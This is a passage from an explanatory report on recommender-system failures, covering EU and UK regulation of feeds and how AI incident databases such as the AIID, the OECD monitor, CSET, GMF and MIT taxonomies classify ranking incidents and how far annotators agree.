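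Some effects of a ranking fault remain after engineers roll back the code. Users still follow the accounts they followed during the fault, and the logs still contain their clicks from that period. If the fault lasted three days and engineers train the ranker on the last 30 days of logs, about a tenth of the training data comes from the faulty feed. Unless engineers remove or mark those records, the next model may learn to reproduce part of the failure.

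### Earlier screening on Instagram in India

In November 2026 Meta announced a change in India that moves one of these checks earlier. EconoTimes' *Meta Changes Instagram Recommendations in India to Limit Suggestive and Violent Posts* (2026) explains that newer AI models now determine whether a post is eligible for recommendation before Instagram shows it to people who don't follow the account. Over the previous year, Meta had tuned its systems for India to keep sexually suggestive and violent posts out of recommendations. These posts can stay on Instagram if they don't break its rules or local law.

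Screening posts before recommending them can spare viewers a bad post they would otherwise have to see and report. But its mistakes are harder to notice, because viewers can't report a harmless post that was wrongly held back, and its author may see only that fewer strangers are watching. The screen can also stop working and let posts through unchecked, as may have happened to Instagram's protections in February 2025, so it still needs separate monitoring to detect such failures.

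As evidence for its change to Instagram in India, Meta said people there now report recommended posts about half as often as a year ago. The Express Tribune's *Meta says it tuned Instagram to curb suggestive, violent content in India* (2026) notes that Meta gave no underlying figures. Meta also did not explain how it made the comparison.

Reports may have halved because recommendations improved, but the total can also fall while one type of harm becomes more common. For example, if 100 reports a year ago consisted of 90 about suggestive posts and 10 about violent ones, and the same number of recommendations now produces 30 and 20, total reports have halved but reports of violence have doubled. People may also have given up on reporting. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing reports per million recommendations for each type of harm, along with the results of reviewing random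 samples from both years under the same rules. Figures from countries without the change would help show whether it caused the fall.

On 10 October, India's technology ministry asked Meta to review its ranking systems so that they don't disproportionately amplify misleading, manipulated or out-of-context material, and to report the measures it had taken. Meta did not link its announcement about suggestive and violent posts to that request, which concerned misleading material. Prokerala's *Reports of unwanted Instagram recommendations in India halved over past year* (2026) notes that Meta plans to publish enforcement information in its transparency reports.

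### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of this testing. Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their services, including the influence of their recommender systems, at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An ordinary change to ranking weights might not trigger the second requirement, even though changing one weight can reorder a whole feed.

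Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and lists testing and adapting their recommender systems as one option. An independent auditor must check each platform's compliance every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 38 protects users more directly by requiring these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A chronological feed qualifies, but so could a list of the most popular posts, which would still reward engagement. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a non-profiled feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back.

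Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask platforms for access to public data. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers can also request internal data, such as exposure logs, through a national regulator. These logs could show how often people saw a flagged post, which outsiders can't learn from test accounts. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request to protect trade secrets or security.

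Early enforcement also covered researchers' access to data. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on this issue in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* identifies X's €120 million fine in December 2025 as the first under the Act. The Commission fined X partly because it found that the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

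### Enforcement against recommender systems in 2026

The European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had not properly assessed how its recommender systems could spread illegal products. A very high percentage of the chargers in the Commission's test purchases failed basic safety tests. These results show that Temu sold dangerous goods, but not how many of the sales came from recommendations. Separate investigations into Temu's recommender systems and addictive design were still open at the time, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*.

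In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from addictive features, including its highly personalised recommender system. It reached similar findings about Instagram and Facebook in July, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. On 24 July it objected to TikTok's settings for minors, which let the feed recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

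In a case announced on 6 November, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced its feed's tendency to draw people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

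The investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so a check on each video would find nothing wrong, as with the products that are dangerous only in combination. The officials said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. They said they did not need the exact algorithm to establish this.

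*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed dispersion, its existing measure against repetition, in its 2025 risk report. TikTok did not state how much repetition it tolerates, and it supported its rating of the remaining risk partly with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals can't show whether it works. A better test would measure how often someone who has watched four videos on a distressing theme gets a fifth among the next ten, with dispersion switched on and off.

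TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design their systems to pass, but this also makes the results hard for independent researchers to check.

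The Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, and stop using viewing time as a signal. Dropping viewing time would stop the ranker from treating a distressed person's lingering as interest, but it would also remove the signal that TikTok has for almost every video, since people watch far more videos than they rate. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" may let a platform comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight, which would produce nearly the same feed.

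Yearly assessments can also become routine and change little. On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that Meta identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The case concerns advertisements rather than the ranking of ordinary posts, but the same duties apply to both.

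### British child safety duties

Britain's Online Safety Act is more specific about what a ranker may show to children. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children, and reassess them before any significant change to the service's design or operation. Under codes of practice from the regulator, Ofcom, in effect since July 2025, services with a relevant risk should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. They should also give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent content and bullying. A company can use different measures if it can show that they meet the same legal duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

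Under Ofcom's codes on illegal content, certain higher-risk services that test recommender changes on their users should also collect safety metrics showing whether a change would expose people to more illegal content, which engagement metrics alone don't show. This helps detect a broken filter, whose effects appear quickly. It is less useful against legal videos that do harm through repetition, or illegal videos that the service fails to recognise.

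### Whether a feed is a legal "automated decision"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes without human involvement if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A personalised feed clearly involves automated processing and profiling, so the dispute is mostly about whether its effects are significant enough.

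Placing one holiday photo third instead of first would be unlikely to qualify. A feed that sends hundreds of extreme diet videos to a girl with anorexia is much more likely to, especially if the whole series counts as a single decision. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities similarly consider that most targeted advertising has no such effect, but that it might if the advertiser exploits a person's known vulnerabilities.

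Even if Article 22 of the GDPR applied to feeds, its remedies would suit a refused loan better. It allows solely automated decisions with a person's explicit consent or where a contract requires them, and then entitles the person to human review. Nobody could review every ordering of a feed that changes several times an hour. The Digital Services Act's option of a feed not based on profiling is more practical, because a user can choose it without proving any harm.

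### Whether platforms must report a ranking failure

The main rule in the EU's AI Act on reporting serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, covers only high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and systems intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary social media feeds or shopping recommendations. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

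Some failures fall under other rules. A ranking fault that showed private posts to strangers could be a personal data breach, which the company would normally have to report to a data protection authority within 72 hours. That rule would not apply to a lost demotion, because it reveals nobody's data.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but not to announce each failure when they find it. The European Commission and Britain's Ofcom can demand internal records, but they have to know what to ask for. Neither the EU nor Britain has a general rule requiring a platform to report a fault like Facebook's to the public or to an AI incident database. The public would learn of it only if the company disclosed it, a regulator or court made it public, or somebody leaked it.

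## How AI incident taxonomies are built and applied

Incident databases depend on public information about a failure, which for a ranking failure may be a single leak or one reporter's test. Editors must first decide whether a report describes an incident. Annotators, who may be people or language models, then label the incident using a taxonomy, a set of fields and labels for comparing incidents.

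### From news story to incident record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) started from a spreadsheet in 2018. Its workshop slides, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), explain that the founders chose the word "incident" because "accidents" and "failures" would have left out intended harms. The database now keeps two kinds of record. A report is a single source document, such as a news article. An incident is the editors' own short account of an event, linked to all the reports about it.

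Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a customer went to hospital after mixing two cleaning products in January that a shop's website had suggested buying together. An editor at the AI Incident Database saves the article as a report and checks whether the database already has the event. If not, the editor applies five questions from the database's current guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): was there a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence?

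To judge the system's causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Here, that depends on whether the customer would have bought the second product anyway. The system need not be the main cause, and the guide lists a harmful ranking or recommendation as one way a system can be involved.

If the story passes, the editor dates the incident to January, when the harm occurred, and writes a description of about 500 characters. Other fields list the system's developer and deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. The title would probably include "reportedly", because editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

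The grouping rules affect how many incidents the database counts. A second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit goes under the same incident. If the list injures another customer in the same way, the editor can record a variant, a separate event involving the same system and similar causes and harms. A study showing that other shops' lists could suggest dangerous pairs would be an "issue", the database's term for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that they introduced this category after a backlog of such reports built up in the review queue.

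*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) identifies recommender systems as a hard case for incident editors, because the harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in any one of them. Its example is a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any of those viewers was directly harmed, but the editors recorded the report as an incident because of the danger to society.

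Under the 2026 guide, a source that reports only a statistical disparity and no identifiable events should count as an issue, so an editor might classify a similar study differently today. The guide also warns, in its advice on service outages, that scale does not establish harm. This makes many stories about ranking systems hard to classify, because they often report how many people saw something but not what happened to them.

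Few people make these decisions. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors. This probably helps consistency, but it also makes the collection depend heavily on what one person finds. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the collection likely overrepresents English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies.

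### Incidents, issues and hazards

The other main definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months before agreeing on it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the wording. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

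- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. The AIID has no exact equivalent, because it counts near misses as incidents and classifies more general risks as issues. An event is a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard working as designed does not usually count.

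The table applies both definitions to four invented events. The classifications are judgments, and an editor could dispute some of them.

| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A customer mixes two products that a shop suggested together and goes to hospital | Incident | Incident |
| A neighbour stops the customer just before the products are mixed | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| Test accounts receive self-harm videos, but nobody identifies a real viewer | Issue | Hazard |
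| A filter removes a violent video before anyone sees it | Usually neither | Probably neither |

A researcher who counts only "incidents" will therefore include near misses when using the AIID but not when using the OECD's data. The AIID also accepts alleged harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires that the system actually led to harm. In practice this difference is smaller, because the OECD's monitor also relies on news articles, which the OECD does not verify.

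Neither definition has become standard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and uses a third that counts both actual harms and near misses.

### CSET's labels for cause and harm

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has produced two taxonomies for the AIID. For the first, two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. The annotators recorded, among other things, the type of harm, the developer, the sector and how independently the system operated. The options for cause were specification, robustness and assurance (defined in the second section), and "unknown".

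The AI Incident Database showed these counts for causes in 2026:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 45 |
| Robustness | 35 |
| Unknown or unclear | 22 |
| Assurance | 16 |

The cause labels add up to 118, but several other fields add up to 100 incidents, so some incidents must have more than one cause label. If every incident has at least one label and "unknown" is never combined with another label, the 18 extra labels belong to between 9 and 18 incidents.

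Because labels overlap, the percentages are easy to misread. Specification applies to 45% of all incidents and 58% of the 78 with a known cause, but makes up only 38% of the labels. Its broad wording may also partly explain its lead over robustness.

Annotators tagged nine incidents as involving a recommendation engine. The page counts each field separately, so readers can't tell from the totals how many of the nine were robustness failures. The tags were also open-ended, so an annotator could have described a feed in other words.

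The severity scale runs from negligible, meaning a minor and easily fixed inconvenience, to critical, meaning many deaths or serious national or global disruption to important interests. Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not rate another 16. Every level above negligible also covers near misses, so a "severe" incident may have injured nobody. Annotators classified the intent as accidental in 72 incidents, deliberate or expected in 4, and unclear in 24.

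CSET's second taxonomy focused on harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists four required elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Many incidents in the database don't meet this test. In the information and communication sector, 59 of 82 incidents met it (72%), as did 19 of 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation (54%). An annotator might place feeds and video services in either sector.

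The second taxonomy also distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable injury, loss or damage, such as the customer's poisoning. Intangible harm, such as exposure to detrimental content or a violation of privacy, either cannot be observed directly or has no physical effect. CSET considers data on tangible harm more consistent and easier to analyse. Much of the alleged harm from feeds is intangible, which is where the taxonomy's labels are least reliable.

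CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents with this taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, then discontinued the work.

### Goals, methods and failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy focuses on technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor presented it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* at a workshop in February 2023. It has separate sets of labels for what a system was meant to do, how engineers built it, and why it failed.

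News stories usually reveal the goal but seldom the technical cause, so annotators work from the first towards the second. Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their method with a case in which Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The process has six steps:

1. Identify the system's goal from the reports, in this case translation.
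2. Find earlier incidents with the same goal. One concerned gender bias in Google Translate, and another a racist translation by a Chinese app.
3. Gather relevant technical knowledge, for example about languages with little training data.
4. Choose likely labels for the methods. One report said Facebook had moved to neural machine translation, so "neural network" fits.
5. Search the database again, this time for incidents with the same methods.
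6. Choose likely failure causes, using everything gathered so far. The labels here were "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

Annotators mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does. They attach the passages that support the label and can add comments explaining their choice. Readers can then see whether a label such as "distribution shift" came from a company's statement or an annotator's guess.

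In a first trial on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, expert annotators marked 49% of labels as known and 51% as potential. They assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when they had to invent new labels, but three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed.

The taxonomy had reached 188 incidents by 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, as it stood in 2026, listed 16 with content recommendation as a known goal and 15 with automated content curation. An incident can have both goals, so the total for the two labels is somewhere between 16 and 31. The page gives these counts for some of the most common technical labels:

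| Label | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network (a method) | 47 | 39 |
| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 |

Generalization failure, in which a model performs badly on cases unlike its training data, is close to what other researchers call a robustness problem. Annotators marked it "known" almost three times as often as "potential", which is surprising because outsiders can rarely inspect a model. They may have inferred the failure from the visible mistake. That inference is fairly safe for a self-driving car that misreads an unusual road sign, but much riskier for a feed, where a lost safety label and a badly trained model can produce the same list of posts.

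The method also has a weakness similar to the feedback loops in recommenders. Annotators use earlier labels as a guide, so a wrong guess about the first few feed incidents could influence the next annotator. Someone still has to check for such errors, though the attached passages and comments make them easier to trace.

GMF is also less useful when nothing technical went wrong. Paeth and colleagues note that the database includes harms from systems that had not failed technically, among them malicious uses and some harms to society as a whole. A recommender that maximizes engagement as its engineers intended could cause such a harm. An annotator could then leave the failure field empty or look for a technical fault that doesn't exist.

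### Labels assigned by language models

The third taxonomy on the AIID's current list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in published research. Its causal fields record whether the main cause was a human or an AI, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. The taxonomy also places each incident in one of seven broad domains, such as misinformation, and in a narrower subdomain.

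A language model assigned these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends the reports on each incident to a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In a first request, the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and chooses the labels. In a second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured information from the first, because the commentary in news reports had led to errors. The tool also stores a short justification of each decision. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

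In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed labels for 988 incidents. The largest subdomain was 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", with 253. Its definition covers systems that don't perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, so it includes both models that fail when their inputs change and models that were never good enough. The count is therefore not directly comparable to CSET's 35.

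The domain of safety failures and limitations had 261 incidents in total, only eight of them in its other four subdomains. One of those four covers AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals, including through reward hacking, which is close to a specification failure. The model could assign only one subdomain to each incident, so an incident with both a poor objective and unreliable predictions appears under a single heading. That heading could be in another domain, since "exposure to toxic content" would suit many feed incidents.

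The OECD's monitor uses language models to screen and classify news events. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest. The models then repeat the process on each article, and the event takes the majority classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

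Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in fields such as severity and country. It also decides whether to merge the event with any of the ten most similar ones already in the monitor. The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards this process produces, around 10 a day and around 30 a day.

Each entry includes an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. This helps readers spot errors, such as a warning classified as an injury. The explanation isn't independent evidence about the cause, because it is based only on news coverage. If every article calls a feed failure a "glitch", the explanation is likely to use the same word.

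The monitor considers a story only if Event Registry has tagged it with an AI concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition, so a story that refers only to Facebook's "feed" might not qualify. The monitor also adds articles to an event for just four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. A feed failure that leaks in March, leads to a fine in September and reaches court the next year could produce three entries, whereas AIID editors would normally file all the stories under one incident.

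### How often annotators agree

Even careful people classify the same story differently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because people's cultural and personal experiences differ. CSET's reviewers tried to settle these differences before publication, whereas Pittaras and McGregor want to use them because they think strong disagreement suggests that a system's failure is hard to diagnose.

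The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has recent figures. Two experts independently classified ten AIID incidents using only the saved reports. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, the study measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

**kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between the two ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.31 for severity, so their disagreement was 69% as large as expected by chance. For the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, their kappa was 0.56.

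Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items. Suppose two annotators check 100 possible harms. Both mark 90 as absent and 2 as present, and each marks 4 as present that the other does not. They agree on 92%, yet kappa is only 0.29, because two people who mark so few harms would agree on most items by chance. Each incident in the study had ten separate severity ratings, many of them probably for harms that did not occur, so this effect may partly explain the study's kappa of 0.31.

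The experts then discussed their differences and settled on a joint answer, which the study used to test eight language models. On severity, cause and domain, several models agreed with the joint answer at least as closely as the experts had agreed with each other. Four models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

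That result is encouraging, but the human baseline is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the two experts disagree on four incidents out of ten, and the joint answer matches each expert on two of those four. The experts then agree with each other on six incidents, but each agrees with the joint answer on eight. A model that matches the joint answer on six would meet the human baseline while doing worse than either expert. The researchers also developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, and they plan to test the method on held-out incidents.

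### What the counts measure

The counts depend on which incidents reached the database and which of those someone annotated. CSET's first taxonomy covers about 100 incidents, and GMF covered fewer than 200 in 2024. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page reports 1,600 labeled incidents. If CSET had annotated a different 100 incidents, the balance between specification and robustness could have been quite different.

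According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents labelled as lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while reports about generated video, voices and images grew to around half the total. A category's share can fall without any system becoming more reliable. For example, if robustness failures stay at 50 a year while reported deepfakes rise from 50 to 150, the share of robustness failures halves from 50% to 25%.

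Intent labels show a similar effect. CSET's annotators labelled only 4 of their 100 incidents deliberate or expected, but on the AIID's MIT page the model labelled 416 of 988 incidents (42%) intentional. The later collection has many more scams and deepfakes. The question also changed. CSET asked whether the people responsible for the system expected its behaviour, while the MIT field can include the intentions of a scammer who used it.

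Calculating a failure rate from an incident count also requires knowing how often the systems ran. Two services might each have five recorded incidents, but if one shows 1.6 billion posts a day and the other 16 million, the second has a hundred times as many recorded incidents per post. Even that comparison would be unreliable if reporters watch the larger service more closely. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using incident counts to compare safety rates without a measure of exposure and an account of the gaps in coverage.

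The 9 and 16 recommender incidents are therefore best used as a list of cases to study. They probably leave out many ranking failures, because a missing post or a demotion that stops working is rarely reported in the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now lists 13 categories on its *Harm Taxonomy* page, including psychological harm, but it rates the severity of single incidents and does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

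### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

Several newer schemes are designed to make records easier to combine or more informative about causes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) addresses differences in structure and detail between the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection. A common format would make their records easier to merge, but it can't supply facts missing from both.

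*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) proposes fields for causes, responsible parties, impacts and how each incident became public, based on 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC. The disclosure field would be useful for studying failures in ranking systems. If most became public through leaks and hardly any through the companies themselves, that would suggest many more remain unknown.

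Aviation has a more developed way of classifying causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a system that classifies the causes of accidents at four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. For a lost demotion, investigators could use such a scheme to record that a label service failed, that nobody was monitoring the alarm, and that managers had understaffed the team. CSET's single term "assurance" covers some of these causes. But investigators need internal records and interviews to fill in those levels, and news reports seldom provide them.

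The most recent scheme classifies responses to incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, started from 9,705 entries in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one article. A language model extracted the reported responses, and the researchers could classify 6,893 entries. They added four categories to an existing MIT taxonomy of safety measures: corrective actions and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. In each collection, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries included at least one response from the new categories.

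The separate category for denial is useful when a platform disputes a finding about its feeds, because it distinguishes a statement to the press from a repair. The labels are still based only on what the article reported, so if a company announces that it has fixed its ranker, the entry lists a corrective action whether or not the fix worked.

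## The same ranking failures classified under different taxonomies

Applying several taxonomies to the same incident makes it easier to see what each one leaves out. The AI Incident Database (AIID) deliberately hosts more than one. The AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* explains that the database offers no single authoritative account because reasonable people can have good reasons to classify an incident differently.

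Three of the cases compared here are in the AIID: the disguised videos on YouTube Kids (AIID 1), Facebook's 2018 change to reward "meaningful social interactions" (AIID 164), and the Facebook bug that stopped some demotions from working (AIID 197). The fourth, the July 2026 test in which YouTube recommended eating disorder videos to simulated teenage girls, is in the OECD's monitor as *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens*.

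### The labels side by side

| Field | YouTube Kids | Facebook's 2018 change | Facebook's bug | YouTube, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause (CSET's first taxonomy) | Unknown or unclear | Not applied | Not applied | Not applied |
| Technical causes (GMF) | 3 known, 5 potential | Applied, none displayed | Applied, none displayed | Not applied |
| Subdomain (MIT) | 1.2, toxic content | 1.2, toxic content | 3.1, false or misleading information | Not applied |
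| Intent (MIT) | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Not applied |
| Type of harm | Psychological (CSET) | None displayed | None displayed | Psychological (OECD) |
| Those harmed | Minors | Users and content creators | Users | Children |

Many classifications are missing because nobody annotated the incidents, not because they were hard to classify. CSET's first taxonomy covers only about 100 incidents. The record for Facebook's 2018 change lists CSET's second taxonomy as applied, but shows only the incident's number under it.

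The GMF causes for YouTube Kids come from an older preview copy of the AI Incident Database. The record's 2026 page still lists GMF as applied, but it shows only a news passage supporting two of the system's goals, content recommendation and content search, so the list of causes may have changed since the preview.

### Eight causes or none

CSET's annotators marked the cause of the YouTube Kids failure as unknown. GMF's annotators gave it eight technical causes:

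- Known: tuning issues, lack of adversarial robustness, and adversarial data.
- Potential: concept drift, generalization failure, misconfigured aggregation, distributional bias, and misaligned objective.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An annotator who suspects that disguised uploads explain the failure can mark that cause as "potential" in GMF. CSET's field has no such option, so the same annotator must choose either "robustness" or "unknown".

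News reports support some of GMF's labels better than others. Uploaders were visibly using familiar characters and harmless tags, so "adversarial data" is well founded. "Tuning issues" is harder to justify as known, because outsiders could not see the filter's settings. "Misaligned objective" is rightly marked as potential, since YouTube has not published how it weighed the signals behind its recommendations.

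CSET's "unknown" is also defensible, because the record covers several kinds of video. The disguised cartoons are a robustness failure under the ordinary-inputs test in the second section. But one of the 14 reports collected by the AI Incident Database describes children watching the conspiracy theorist David Icke's videos in the app. Those videos presumably got through without a disguise, which suggests the filter was also not good enough for ordinary uploads.

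The incident's length adds to the difficulty because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, an operator may change its models and safeguards during a long incident, which gives annotators more possible causes to consider. The failure that let a video through in 2015 may differ from the one that did so in 2018. The AIID dates the incident from 19 May 2015, while CSET's second taxonomy gives an estimated year of 2016, although its instructions ask for the earliest occurrence.

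### A software fault filed under misinformation

The MIT labels put Facebook's bug under "false or misleading information". That fairly describes much of what users saw, but Meta confirmed that the cause was a software bug. Someone looking for technical failures would probably search MIT's domain for system safety, failures and limitations, which had 261 incidents in 2026. They would find none of the three AIID cases there.

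An earlier copy of the Facebook record in the AI Incident Database placed the bug in that domain, under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". Both copies list the same four news reports, so new evidence doesn't explain the change. A language model assigns these labels, so a newer model or revised instructions might explain it.

The label for Facebook's 2018 change also differs between versions of the record. The English version, AI Incident Database's *Facebook "News Feed" Allegedly Boosted Misinformation and Violating Content*, classified it under subdomain 3.2, "pollution of information ecosystem". A later Japanese version, *Facebookの「ニュースフィード」は、MSI指標の使用後に誤情報や違反コンテンツを増やしたとされる*, puts it under exposure to toxic content. The later label is probably better, because the definition of 3.2 refers to highly personalised, AI-generated misinformation, whereas people wrote the angry posts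 on Facebook in 2018.

It is harder to call either label for the bug wrong. In the AI Incident Database's definitions, subdomain 3.1 covers systems that inadvertently spread incorrect information, 1.2 covers exposure to violence and pornography, and 7.3 covers systems that don't perform reliably. The bug fits all three, but the model had to choose one. Subdomains 3.1 and 1.2 describe what people saw, and only 7.3 describes a system that stopped working properly.

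Relabelling one incident barely affects a total of 261, but it moves a category's share by about six percentage points among the 16 incidents in which GMF's annotators marked content recommendation as a known goal.

Researchers can reduce this problem by searching on the system's goal instead of the MIT domain, then reading the reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* also lists possible causes for each incident, which a language model identifies from the AIID's reports. This makes causes easier to search for, but the reports may not contain enough detail to identify them. The press coverage of Facebook's bug, for example, did not explain how the bug worked.

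### An OECD entry without a cause

The OECD's entry on YouTube labels the industry (media), those affected (children), the harm (psychological) and the system's task (organisation and recommenders). It also lists two of the OECD's AI principles, safety and human wellbeing, but has no field for the cause.

OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025) describes a malfunction and lists another of these principles, "Robustness and digital security", alongside seven others, including fairness and democracy. With so many principles listed, the label is weak evidence that the model identified a robustness failure. The written explanation is more useful for identifying the cause, because it attributes the disappearance of Facebook groups to a bug.

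The explanation for the YouTube entry states that the recommendations "can cause injury or harm", then classifies the event as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential". But the girls in the test were simulated, and a test without an identified victim looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definition.

YouTube very likely makes similar suggestions to some real girls, so "incident" may be the right label, but the test did not establish that any real girl received them. Anyone who counts incidents as proven harm should check whether the people in them were real.

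The entry also leaves out the fall in harmful recommendations since 2024, so this partial improvement appears in an incident count as one more failure.

### What "unintentional" includes

MIT gives all three AIID cases the same causal labels: the AI was the main cause, the problem arose after deployment, and the outcome was unintentional. These labels are reasonable for Facebook's bug, since nobody has suggested that the company meant to cancel its own demotions.

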